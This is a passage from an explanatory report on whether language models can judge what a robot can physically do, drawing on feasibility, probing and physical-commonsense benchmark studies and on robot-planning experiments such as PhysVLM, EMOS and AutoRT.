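Larger models did no better on this comparison. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters got 17%, while a smaller model from the previous Gemma generation got 41%. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at many points in training. Pythia's scores on the other comparisons improved during training, but on this one they never rose above chance, and the larger models got slightly worse. Predicting text well may even encourage the mistake, since a word that fits the topic is usually a better guess than one that doesn't.

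Word frequency is a possible confound because models gave common words higher probabilities whether or not those words made sense. Michaelov and colleagues controlled for frequency statistically, and relatedness and typicality still made a difference.

For a household robot, the vacuum reply is an error of this kind. "Vacuum" is closely related to cleaning up, so a sentence in which a robot vacuums a spill will seem natural. An old T-shirt would work better but is less expected in such a sentence. If the planner's score works like those in the bottom row, the planner will tend to choose the vacuum.

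### Physical impossibility

A laptop buying a teacher is impossible because a laptop isn't the kind of thing that can buy, and it's hard to imagine what the sentence would mean. The impossible instructions a robot gets, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, are usually easy to understand. A model's success or failure on sentences that test animacy (whether the thing acting is alive) may therefore not predict how well it judges robot instructions.

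Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, separate how likely an event is from whether it is possible. They wrote 70 everyday actions, each with four kinds of ending. "Chilling a drink using" continues with "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). People sorted the descriptions into these categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the last. They agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable descriptions, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable ones. Most disagreements were between neighboring categories. Another group rated how likely each event was from 0 to 100, and the average ratings for the four kinds were 92.2, 45.6, 5.0 and 4.2. People could therefore tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but rated both as about equally unlikely.

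For the models, Hu and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is larger for less expected text:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

Here p is the beginning ("chilling a drink using") and c is the ending. To control for length, they averaged surprisal over the tokens in the ending. For all five neural models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Frequency doesn't explain this, because the inconceivable endings were the most common in text, which should have made them less surprising. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not reliably separate the four categories.

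This result is more favorable to language models than the medication result, but the two do not conflict. Hu and colleagues did not deliberately pair an impossible ending that fits the topic with a possible one that doesn't. Their main result is also an average over 70 items, and they say that comparisons within single items "largely" followed the same order, so some items may be exceptions.

The scores also had no natural cutoff between possible and impossible events. People gave nearly every impossible event a likelihood close to zero, while the models' surprisal for those events varied widely. A planner could use such scores to rank options, often sensibly, but it would have trouble using them to decide that none of the options will work, because a surprisal that marks one action as impossible may be ordinary for another.

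Hu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo, through its training. It separated impossible endings from inconceivable ones fairly early, and improbable endings from impossible ones last. A robot needs that last distinction most, since it often has to improvise with something unusual that works.

They give reasons to doubt that more text will make probability a measure of possibility. Writers leave the obvious unsaid and report the unusual, so how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. Writers also use fiction and metaphor. "Dragon" is a likely word in a sentence about a wizard, and "baking a cake inside a freezer" might be a loose way to describe making tiramisu. The human participants were told to take every description literally, and there is no obvious way to apply that instruction to a probability.

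### What the models represent internally

Before a language model produces any probabilities, its layers turn each piece of text into long lists of numbers. These internal states can contain information that is less clear in the final score. Kauf and colleagues found early signs of this when they trained a simple classifier on the internal states. In the models' later layers, it separated possible from impossible events about as well as the same kind of classifier trained on human ratings, but it did worse on events that were merely unlikely.

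Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, went further with a method that needs very little training:

1. Give the model two descriptions from different categories, such as baking a cake in an oven and baking it in a freezer.
2. Record the internal state at the period that ends each sentence, and subtract one list of numbers from the other.
3. Average these differences over all the pairs in Hu and colleagues' set.
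4. For a new pair of sentences, measure how far each one's internal state lies along this average difference, and compare the two.

In symbols, with r₊ and r₋ for the two internal states,

v = average of (r₊ − r₋), and score(x) = r(x) · v

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The list v works like a direction in the model's internal space, from impossible toward probable, for example. Lepori and colleagues computed one for each pair of categories and then tested them on sentences from other studies, including those of Kauf and colleagues and the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues had used.

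In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories. Results for smaller models were mixed, and sentence probability sometimes did better. On pairs where a related but nonsensical word competes with an unrelated but possible one, sentence probability was systematically wrong and the directions were reliable. Lepori and colleagues classify these animacy violations as inconceivable, so neither result concerns physical impossibility.

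Their comparison with human judgments is closer to what a robot needs. Participants in an earlier study had decided whether it was possible for someone to clean a cloud or stay awake for five years. Lepori and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the share of people who said yes, once from positions along three of the directions and once from sentence probability. These are some of their examples, with the language model Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters):

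| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability barely change between five hours and five years, although five hours is easy and five years would kill a person. The predictions from the directions fall as people's judgments do, but not far enough at the longest durations. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the directions give three numbers per sentence and the probability gives one. However, randomly chosen directions also gave three numbers, and they did worse.

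The direction separating probable from improbable events closely follows people's ratings of how likely an event is. The direction separating improbable from impossible events is harder to interpret, because it correlates with several things, including how easy the event is to imagine, whether the sentence makes sense and whether it is grammatical. It may therefore partly measure odd language.

### Using what is inside

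If a model's internal state shows more clearly than its output score whether an event is possible, a planner could use the internal state instead. An engineer would need labeled examples and access to that internal state. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not usually provide this access. The engineer would also have to test the method on the robot's own commands, since "pick up the sponge" looks little like "Someone is about to clean a cloud."

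It's less clear how much the model itself uses this information. Lepori and colleagues added the directions to the internal states of two models as the models wrote. As expected, the text became more surprising as the direction changed from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But when they pushed Gemma toward "impossible" and had it say what someone fixed a car with, it produced "laser" and "3D printer", which are possible, as well as "broken mirror". Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

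Better access to a model's internal state also can't supply facts that the text left out. Reading that state might let us rule out cleaning a cloud, but we could not use it to find the coke can in SayCan's kitchen.

Asking the model directly is simpler than reading its internal states. An engineer can ask whether the robot can "discard the can" and whether it can "throw away the can", then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each question, instead of comparing the probabilities of the two phrases. A rare word like "discard" or a longer phrase then doesn't directly lower the score. The wording can still influence the answer, and a topic-related word might make "yes" more likely. The question can also tell the model to take the description literally, an instruction Hu and colleagues' participants received.

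None of these studies shows how much this helps, because they asked people questions but measured the models' probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues did so on purpose, to study the knowledge a model uses in predicting text, apart from its ability to answer questions. They used only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The models' failures therefore don't show that a current chat assistant would say a brake can write a parking ticket. But an assistant that answers such questions correctly, as question-answering tests of physical knowledge require, may still write an impossible step into a plan, because it writes the plan by choosing likely words.

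A question can also name the agent, but in most of these studies the agent is an unnamed "someone" or a human with a job, such as a teacher or a nanny. The right answer for a person may be wrong for a robot. For example, a person can lift a full kettle, which is too heavy for a gripper that can hold only 200 grams.

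## What do physical-commonsense tests show about models as judges of feasibility?

Several research groups have written sets of questions about everyday objects to test models' knowledge of the physical world, and developers often report the scores when they release a model. Whether a high score is a sign that the model can judge what a robot can do depends on what it takes to answer the questions.

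### Questions in words

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) contains pairs of household tips in which one tip works better than the other. Paid workers looked at a page on instructables.com, a site where users explain how to build, cook and repair things, and then wrote a goal, a way to reach it, and a similar-sounding way that would fail. In one item, the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. One option is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go. The other is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Answering correctly requires knowing that the bottle sucks up the yolk only when it springs back.

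About 60% of the pairs of tips differ by only one or two words. RoBERTa, the best of the three models in the 2019 test, chose correctly 77.1% of the time after training on about 16,000 other pairs. The majority vote among people was correct on 94.9% of pairs. RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when the two tips differed by the word "spoon", 75% for "water", which has many more uses, and close to 50% for "before" and "after". Some items don't test whether a tip works. For example, both tips for setting all the clocks in a house accurately could work, and the right answer is the more convenient one.

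*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) contains 18,736 questions, generated by filling 14 templates with common objects. In one template, a person drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model has to choose the one most likely to break. Other templates cover weight, height, and whether things stack, roll or slide. The best model without extra training on question answering scored 31.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. UnifiedQA, which had such training, scored 46.7%. The researchers call the questions trivial for people but did not measure human performance.

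Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *NEWTON*, asked people to rate about 700 kinds of object on eight properties, such as brittleness, stiffness and sharpness, and turned the ratings into 160,000 questions. Some require the model to rate an object, as people had. Others describe a situation without naming the property that matters, such as someone preparing a table as a play area for children and deciding which to remove from the scissors, pizza, cake and banana. GPT-4 scored 49.7% for agreement with the ratings, on a measure where the people themselves scored 84.4%, but it answered 87.7% of the situation questions correctly.

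The situations are easier partly because the team kept only extreme ratings on which at least three in four people agreed. The scissors are clearly sharp and the other three objects clearly aren't. A robot also has to deal with objects in between, such as a bottle that is slightly too heavy.

In one NEWTON situation, a robot sorts objects by tossing them into bins, and the model has to say which object to remove. GPT-4 scored 50.8% on it, its lowest result among the nine situations. The low score may not mean that the model judges robots badly, because the template as printed is confusing. The object to remove is springy and hard to break, while the other three are not springy and break easily. The springy one might bounce out of the bin, but the others could shatter, so it is unclear why the springy one should be removed.

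*Global PIQA* (2025) extends the PIQA format to 141 language varieties, with more than 350 contributors. It covers everyday knowledge more broadly, including local foods and customs. One part has 100 two-option items for each variety, which contributors mostly wrote in that language. The other has 103 four-option questions in English, which the team machine-translated and native speakers corrected. Some of these questions relied on physical distinctions that not all languages make. The team dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both.

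### Questions about images and video

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,002 four-option questions about images and video. They cover the properties and positions of objects, conditions in the scene such as light and temperature, and events such as collisions. Reviewers checked that nobody could answer the questions from common sense without seeing the images or video. Mass and elasticity are rarely visible in a single photograph, so many questions come with a video or several images. For example, a question in this style (invented here) might show two identical-looking balls falling to the floor and ask which is more elastic. The model would have to notice which ball bounces higher.

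People answered 95.87% of the PhysBench questions correctly. GPT-4o, the best of the 75 models, got 49.49%, and most models got about 40%. On questions about conditions in the scene, GPT-4o got 30.15%, barely better than guessing. Chow and colleagues attribute most of the mistakes to misperceiving the image or lacking the relevant knowledge.

PAC Bench, the test by Gundawar and colleagues, comes closest to testing feasibility because it covers conditions that must hold before a robot can act. The property questions are multiple choice, such as whether an object's density is high or low. For affordances, the model lists what one can do with an object, and for constraints, it judges whether something in the scene prevents an action. One constraint question is whether you can keep the food on the plate, and the expected answer is no because the plate is upside down.

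The constraint scores were very low. Averaging each model's scores over the simulated scenes gives about 31% for Qwen 3, the best model, and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper lists Qwen 3's average as 3.3%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) Several models scored zero on nearly everything. No model scored above 20% from any camera position on whether one object would sit stably on another.

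It's hard to tell how much of this comes from ignorance of physics. Every simulated scene contains an obstacle, so a model that always answers "yes, the robot can do it" would score zero. A model that correctly answers "no" but gives the wrong reason may also score zero. Some other zeros in PAC Bench look like failures of the test procedure. Qwen 3 got 0% on all six properties in photographs from a humanoid robot, although the questions were multiple choice and guessing would have got some right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0% on color in photographs from the web but 50.2% in the robot's photographs, so the 0% can't be due to an inability to see color.

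The samples are also small. Each type of simulated constraint has ten scenes, photographed from three positions. When one object blocked another, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this in nine of the ten scenes from the front but only three from the robot's position. Gundawar and colleagues report no human scores alongside the models', so the size of the gap between models and people is unknown.

### How much room is left

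Scores on two-option and four-option tests aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on one and 25% on the other. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k)/n, which gives k = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

The table applies this correction to the best scores in the papers that introduced the tests. The human scores are uncorrected, and a dash means the paper's main results don't include one. The table omits PAC Bench because its constraint questions have no fixed number of options.

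| Test | Options | Best model score | Corrected for guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 77.1% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 54% | 94.9% |
| PROST | 4 | 46.7% (UnifiedQA, 2021) | 29% | – |
| NEWTON, situations | 4 | 87.7% (GPT-4, 2023) | 84% | – |
| PhysBench | 4 | 49.5% (GPT-4o, 2025) | 33% | 95.9% |
| Global PIQA, local items | 2 | over 90% (2026) | over 80% | – |
| Global PIQA, translated | 4 | over 90% (2026) | over 87% | – |

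The 2019 and 2021 scores are out of date. Global PIQA tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the closed models average more than 90% on both the local items and the translated questions. Gemma 4, the best open-weight model tested, scored 84.9% on the local items and 82.4% on the translated questions. The best models are therefore close to the maximum score on written questions about household physics, at least in languages with plenty of text.

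*Global PIQA* argues from the large differences in scores between languages that models can still improve on the test. Gemma 4 averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best system scored 33%. That low score matters to people who want to use these models in Ekpeye. But the translated questions describe the same objects in every language, so if a model answers them in English and fails in Ekpeye, the gap is evidence of trouble with the language and only weak evidence about its grasp of physics.

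When the image tests appeared, models had far more room to improve on them. But those scores are for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and more recent models may do much better. Progress on PhysBench would be easy to interpret because humans score about 96%. It would be harder to interpret on PAC Bench, for the reasons above.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can sometimes choose the correct option without knowing anything about the objects. People who write wrong answers tend to leave traces, such as a certain tone or choice of words, and a model trained on thousands of their items can learn to recognize them. Bisk and colleagues tried to remove such traces from PIQA. They trained BERT on 5,000 items, then trained simple classifiers on BERT's internal representations of the remaining items, and discarded items whose answers the classifiers predicted too easily.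 This filter removes only the patterns that those classifiers could find. They also compared the vocabulary and length of the correct and incorrect tips and found them nearly the same.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues provided no training items, so a model can't learn the writers' habits from PROST. They also asked every question about objects with the four options in every possible order. The order should make no difference, but on average the models were right 40% of the time when the correct object came last in the description and 9% of the time when it came third. Changing "most" to "least" in a question changed the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy by an average of 30.6 percentage points. If a model can identify the object most likely to break, reversing the question shouldn't change its accuracy that much. The order effects also mean that the correction for guessing is only approximate,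 because the models weren't guessing evenly.

The models in that test are small and old, and a current assistant would probably do better on both checks. The checks are still worth running on any new test, because they take little effort and can reveal a shortcut that the overall score doesn't show.

A model may also have already seen the test items. PIQA has been online for years, and its writers took their ideas from a public website, so a model trained on web text may have encountered a question, its answer or the original tip. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wrote their own templates to reduce this risk, and Global PIQA forbids developers to train on its data, but neither precaution rules it out. Memorization isn't always a fault, since a person who has read about the bottle trick does know that it works. But a high score on familiar tips is weak evidence that a model can judge an unfamiliar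 one, and robots often face combinations of objects that nobody has written about.

Results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's answer. Global PIQA scores models without instruction training by comparing the probabilities of the written solutions, corrected for length. This brings back some distortions of sentence probability, such as a preference for common words. It scores assistants by their replies to a prompt containing the question.

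### From a household tip to a question about a robot

Apart from the image tests, most of these tests leave out what distinguishes a feasible action from a plausible one. The actor is usually a person or unspecified, the answer needs no measurements, and nobody carries it out. Suppose someone wants a Franka Panda, an arm used in many robotics laboratories, to separate the egg with the water bottle. The Panda's standard gripper has two fingers that open to about 8 centimeters. The table turns the PIQA item into a feasibility question step by step.

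| Question | What it adds | What could make the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two tips works? | Nothing, this is the original item | Nothing, because one option is always right |
| Will squeezing the bottle and letting go lift the yolk? | The tip by itself, without a worse one for comparison | The bottle is too stiff to squeeze |
| Can a Panda do it? | The body | The bottle is 9 centimeters wide |
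| Can it do it now? | The current state | The cap is on, or the yolk has broken |
| How far should the fingers close, and how fast should they open? | Quantities | Every setting drops the bottle or breaks the yolk |
| Can the robot's policy do that? | The skill | The policy only opens or closes the gripper fully |
| Does it work? | The outcome of real attempts | It works twice in ten attempts |

The tip and the correct answer to the PIQA item stay the same throughout, but the information needed for the next answer changes. A language model can compare the widths of the bottle and the gripper if the prompt includes both. A photograph would help with the cap, but not much with the bottle's stiffness or the policy's skill.

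The quantities are easy to overlook because the word "release" doesn't specify them. A person loosens their fingers just enough for the bottle to spring back and feels when it starts to slip. The Panda's fingers also have to hold the bottle up while letting it expand. If they open too far, the bottle falls into the egg. Answering a PIQA item never requires this information, because both options are in words and the reader can assume a human hand.

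PAC Bench comes closer to the later questions because it presents one proposed action instead of two, along with a picture of the scene. But it doesn't specify which robot will act, so it doesn't cover questions about skill and execution. PhysBench's videos can show how an object behaves when something moves it, which helps in estimating stiffness or weight, but each question still has four written answers, only one of them right.

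### What the scores are good for

One defense of these tests is that they measure knowledge a model needs to judge feasibility, even if that knowledge isn't enough. A model that treats pushing harder as a way to create suction will suggest the wrong method to any robot, however good its arm. On this view, a low score can rule a model out as a judge, but a high score doesn't show that it is a good one. That is reasonable for a well-made test, but a low score shouldn't rule out a model if the items are confusing or in a language it handles poorly.

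The knowledge also doesn't have to be in the language model, as SayCan's separate affordance score showed. A robot can succeed with a planner that does badly on these questions if another component has the missing information. The argument that the model needs this knowledge is stronger when it judges feasibility alone.

Bisk and colleagues expected that someone might match people on PIQA by training heavily on similar text, but wrote that this was "very much *not the point*". They wanted language models to give robots a useful starting point, which the robots would refine through interaction.

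The best evidence that physical knowledge helps a robot comes from Chow and colleagues, who tested two ways to improve the physical understanding of the vision-language model that guides a robot's movements in a system called MOKA. One was to train the model further on PhysBench data. The other was to add PhysAgent, which gives the model a store of physical knowledge and separate vision tools, such as one for estimating depth. PhysAgent had raised GPT-4o's PhysBench score by 18.4%. Both methods improved MOKA's performance on five manipulation tasks.

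This is encouraging, but the experiment shows only that extra training and tools helped one robot system, not that a model with a higher score would judge feasibility better. To test that, researchers would need to run the same robot with many models and check whether higher-scoring models succeed more often. Ideally, the test would include tasks the robot can't do, so that refusing is sometimes the right answer.

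Scores on physical-commonsense tests may be only loosely related to how well models judge feasibility, because scores don't always carry over even between similar tests. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained UnifiedQA further on PIQA, its score on PROST went down. They suspect that the model learned PIQA's style and vocabulary more than any physics the two tests share. Gundawar and colleagues found a similar mismatch within PAC Bench. GPT-4.1 Mini got none of the simulated constraint questions right, yet it scored highest, between 19% and 25%, on questions about photographs from a real humanoid robot. Those scores differ in steps of about 1.9 points, which suggests there were roughly 53 questions, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

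## Do models judge a robot by what a human body could do?

Turning a bowl while folding in egg whites takes two hands, though a recipe with that step may not mention hands. Most writing and video about everyday tasks involves people, and much of what models learn from therefore assumes a human body. One hypothesis is that a model asked about a robot answers as if the robot had a human body, with two hands, fingers, a sense of touch, and human reach and strength.

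Two simpler explanations predict many of the same mistakes. The prompt may not have told the model which robot would act. If it mentions only "the robot", the model can't work out that the gripper opens 8 centimeters. Or the model may have had the specification but reasoned badly, for example by misjudging the width of a jar in a photograph.

The human-body hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the model assumes human abilities wherever the robot's description leaves something out, and engineers can fix this by writing a fuller description. In the strong form, the model assumes human abilities even when the prompt describes the robot's limits. That would be a worse problem, because the engineers would think they had dealt with those limits.

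### What one arm can't do in a kitchen

The Franka Panda's manufacturer lists a payload of 3 kilograms and a maximum reach of 855 millimeters, and the arm's standard gripper opens to 80 millimeters. The table compares a person with one Panda fixed to a kitchen counter.

| Action | Person | Panda | What stops the Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot with 4 liters of water in it | Yes | No | The water alone weighs 4 kilograms |
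| Fetch a bowl from a shelf 1.5 meters away | Yes | No | The arm is too short and can't move its base |
| Pick up a grapefruit 10 centimeters wide | Yes | No | The fingers don't open far enough |
| Hold a loose jar and unscrew its lid | Yes | No | The second job needs a second arm |
| Close a drawer while holding a bag of chips | Yes | Not in the usual way | The only gripper is full |

Some of these limits apply only to one way of doing the task. A bowl 20 centimeters wide won't fit between the fingers, but the gripper can pinch its rim. The Panda could unscrew the lid if a clamp held the jar. A judge that only compares the object's width with the gripper's opening will reject some feasible actions.

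SayCan's robot has only one arm, so it has to set the chips down before it can close the drawer. A plan written for a person would probably omit that step, because a person has a free hand. Each step in such a plan may be feasible on its own, but the plan still fails at the drawer.

### Drawing the robot's reach into the picture

Reach is the limit that researchers have tested most directly. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVLM*, gave vision-language models a reachability map, a picture of the scene with everything beyond the robot's reach shaded gray. A program makes the map as follows:

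1. It samples many combinations of joint angles, within the range that each joint allows.
2. For each combination, it calculates where the end of the arm would be.
3. It records those positions in a three-dimensional grid of small cubes.
4. It takes the points that the robot's depth camera measured and converts them to positions relative to the robot.
5. It looks up each point in the grid and shades the regions that fall outside the recorded cubes.

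The second step multiplies one matrix per joint:

p = T₁T₂…Tₙ · p₀

Each T describes where one joint puts the next part of the arm, p₀ is the origin of the gripper's own coordinates, and p is its position relative to the robot's base. The joint dimensions and angle limits come from the robot's specification. The calculation covers only position and, as described, doesn't account for obstacles, weight, or whether the gripper can approach from a useful angle.

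PhysVLM is a small vision-language model with one image encoder for the photograph and another for the map. A 3-billion-parameter language model combines their outputs with the question and writes an answer. The model only has to find the object in the photograph and check whether the same place on the map is gray, so it never has to interpret the joint dimensions.

The team's benchmark, EQA-phys, has 1,000 questions about four simulated arms, including the Panda, and 300 about two real arms. A typical question is whether an object is within the robot's reach. The table shows scores with and without the map. The figures for PhysVLM, the team's own model, come from a separate test in which the team removed the map.

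| Model | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.8 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| PhysVLM, real arms | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| PhysVLM, simulated arms | 58.8 | 74.8 |

These scores differ from the percentage of correct answers. A language model gave each correct answer 5 points and each incorrect one 1 point, and the team converted the average into a percentage. If they did so by dividing by 5, a model that got everything wrong would score 20, and GPT-4o's 57 would mean that about 46% of its answers were correct.

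PhysVLM's advantage over the commercial models is also narrower than its overall score of 71 suggests. On the two real arms, GPT-4o with the map scored 66.6 and 68.1, while PhysVLM scored 64.1 and 63.0. PhysVLM led only on the simulated arms, and its training data included examples from the same simulator with the same four arms.

The gains from the map support the missing-information explanation, because the photograph alone doesn't show how far the arm extends. But GPT-4o still made many mistakes when the answer was drawn on the map, so some of its errors came from misreading the map. Neither result shows that the models assumed human reach. To test that, we would need to know whether they called an object reachable more often when a person could have reached it, and the scores don't separate wrong "yes" answers from wrong "no" answers.

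Zhou and colleagues also tested planning on tasks such as putting one object into another. When everything was in reach, GPT-4o succeeded 75.9% of the time and PhysVLM 69.2%. When some objects were out of reach, the robot had to move closer first, and success fell to 35.8% for GPT-4o and 48.4% for PhysVLM. GPT-4o seems to have planned as if the objects were in reach. The human-body hypothesis predicts this, but we would expect the same from any planner without information about reach.

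### Written descriptions of each robot

A description of a robot's body can cover more than its reach. In *EMOS*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a planner for teams of different robots in simulated houses. The robots were a drone, a four-legged robot with an arm, and two wheeled robots with different arms. Each robot gets a "resume" made from its URDF file, the standard file that lists a robot's parts and joints. A language model summarizes the file in words, and a program calculates numbers such as the space the arm can reach. The language models then divide up the task, and each robot's own model checks whether its share is feasible. The researchers kept only tasks in which each robot could do some of the work but not all of it. For example, a wheeled robot can't fetch something from upstairs.

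Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 519 of these tasks and removed parts of the system to see what they contributed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 37.8% |
| Resume without the numbers | 23.6% |
| Human-written role description instead of a resume | 15.6% |
| No group discussion or task assignment | 15.2% |

The numbers mattered most in tasks that involved moving objects. Without them, success on rearranging objects on one floor fell from 28.35% to 9.20%. On simpler tasks the words contributed most, probably because part names such as "wheel" and "leg" already show how a robot gets around.

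This is good evidence that a detailed description helps a planner, and that a few sentences from a person may not be enough. It is weaker evidence about why, because the full system could also write code to check whether a position was within an arm's reach, so it had help with the reasoning as well as more information. The simulator also attached an object to the gripper on contact, so the test couldn't show whether a model assumed the robots had human hands.

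### When the limits are already in the prompt

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) states a robot's limits in the prompt and tests whether models respect them. One prompt describes a robot that can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms, and can't lift anything heavier. The model then sees an image and has to point to the objects that meet the constraints. The test has 164 image-constraint pairs, and every image contains at least one object that breaks the constraint. An answer counts as a violation if any of the model's points lands on such an object.

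Models available in September 2025 had violation rates from 38.6% to 75%. Gripper shape and type caused the most violations for Claude Opus 4.1 and tied for the most for GPT-5, though the test may contain more cases of that kind. In one example, the robot has a simple clamp gripper and can't lift an object if the weight is so far to one side that the object would rotate out of its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to hold the object. A human hand can stop that rotation by wrapping around a handle, so the models may have been relying on descriptions of human grasps. They may also have misjudged where the object's weight was.

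These failures show that missing specifications are not the whole explanation, and at least one of them had nothing to do with bodies. A robot with sensitive sensors in its gripper had to avoid anything hot from friction, and the image showed a smoking rope. The model correctly identified the rope as the hazard but then pointed to it, because it misread the request as asking for objects that violated the constraint.

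Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors by training a model on only 200 examples to list every object in the image, mark whether each one satisfied the constraint, and point only to those that did. It then violated constraints less often than any of the major models they tested. Two hundred examples are too few to teach a model much about grippers, so the improvement probably came from a better procedure. That favors the bad-reasoning explanation, although the training examples came from the same process as the test and the model may have learned the test's format.

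Newer models may do better. Google DeepMind's April 2026 model card for *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* describes a "substantially improved" capacity to respect physical safety constraints, but the card itself gives no figures. The company also claims on its product page for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots can recognize one another's "unique physical strengths" when they divide up a task, but it doesn't describe a test of this there.

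### Rejecting tasks the robot can't do

A model that takes a robot's limits into account should reject some tasks. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of one-armed mobile robots that worked in Google's offices, with a language model proposing their tasks. The prompt included rules about the robot's body, such as that it couldn't lift anything heavier than a book, and that it couldn't open a bottle because that takes two arms. The language model then reviewed the proposals and rejected those that broke the rules.

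People judged 31 of 259 sampled proposals unsafe or infeasible. The filter caught 17 of them (55%). It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, which the team considered the less serious mistake. The 14 bad tasks it missed were all meant for human operators steering the robots by remote control, and the operators turned them down. The team attributes the misses to the prompt for those tasks, which asked for variety.

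Putting a rule in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model applies it, even when the rule appears at both the proposal and the review. The count of 31 bad tasks combines safety problems with physical limits, so it doesn't show how often the model overlooked the robot's single arm.

### Changing only the body

A direct test of the human-body hypothesis would keep the scene and the task the same and change only the body. Kemmeren, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Which objects help me to act effectively?*. They point out that people annotate affordance datasets from a human point of view. A dataset may record that a door handle can be turned, even though that depends on the robot having a suitable gripper. Their system instead gives ChatGPT 3.5 a description of the robot and asks which objects would serve the robot's purpose.

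They described a small robot (25 centimeters tall, 5 kilograms) and a large one (50 centimeters, 50 kilograms) and asked what each could safely stand on. The answers were the same for four of the six types of object. For the other two, the answers were that only the small robot could stand on a book or a wooden stool, while both could stand on a plastic or metal stool.

The description therefore affected the answers, which counts against the idea that the model always assumes a human body. That assumption also makes the answer about the wooden stool hard to explain, since many adults weigh more than 50 kilograms and stand on wooden stools without trouble. That answer is probably wrong for the robot too, because a wooden stool is unlikely to be weaker than a plastic one. Kemmeren and colleagues did not test the answers on real stools, so their table does not show that the model got better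 at judging feasibility.

*Embodied4C* (2025) tests vision-language models on cars, drones and robot arms, but the environments and sensors change along with the body, so it can't isolate the body's effect. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) changes only the instruction and fixes the physical state and available actions, whereas we need an experiment that changes the body and fixes the instruction. In *Robobench* (2025), a test of models as robot planners, common failures include misidentifying the type of robot, so some errors may come from models reasoning correctly about the wrong body.

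There is little direct evidence that models judge robots by what a human body could do. The hypothesis is a reasonable guess about what models learn from human text, and some of their mistakes fit it, but none of these experiments compares a model's errors with what a person could have done. The other two explanations have better support, because models improve when they get the missing information but still make mistakes.

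### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Such an experiment needs actions on which people and the robot differ in both directions. These are examples for the Panda.

| | The Panda can | The Panda can't |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can** | Pick up an apple 7 centimeters wide | Pick up a grapefruit 10 centimeters wide |
| **A person can't** | Hold a 2-kilogram pan still for an hour | Lift a full refrigerator |

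Researchers would ask models about the same actions in the same scenes while varying the prompt. The prompt would mention only "a robot", name the Panda, give the Panda's full specification, or give that specification plus the measured width and weight of each object. Naming the Panda is useful because its specifications are online and the model may have learned them. Researchers would also ask each question about other bodies, including a person's. To establish the right answers, operators would attempt the doubtful actions by remote control, as in *RoboGene*.

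If the errors come from missing information, most should disappear once the prompt contains the specification. If they come from bad reasoning, they should remain but become less common when the prompt supplies the measurements, and they shouldn't depend on what a person could do. If the strong form of the human-body hypothesis is right, the remaining errors should lean toward the answer for a person. The model would wrongly answer that the Panda can pick up the grapefruit and that it can't hold the pan for an hour. A model that answers "yes" too often would get the grapefruit wrong but not the pan, and it would also answer that the Panda can lift the refrigerator.

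Another condition would give a person the same limits as the robot, such as having only one free hand and having to use tongs that open 8 centimeters. If the model judges the person correctly and the robot incorrectly, difficulty with the measurements can't be the reason.

The experiment would have to be much larger than a table of six objects. Reliably distinguishing a 50% error rate from a 60% one takes about 400 separate cases in each group, or fewer if every condition uses the same cases.

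## Why do models that judge well in text worlds do worse in physical ones?

A text world is a simulated environment that describes its state and accepts actions in words. It usually has no robot body, so it doesn't test whether an arm can reach or hold something. Researchers use text worlds to train and test language models because they run quickly and give clear results. But a model that picks the right steps in a text world may fail when the same task involves a camera and an arm, partly because many of the judgments the task requires were already built into the text world.

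### What a text world supplies

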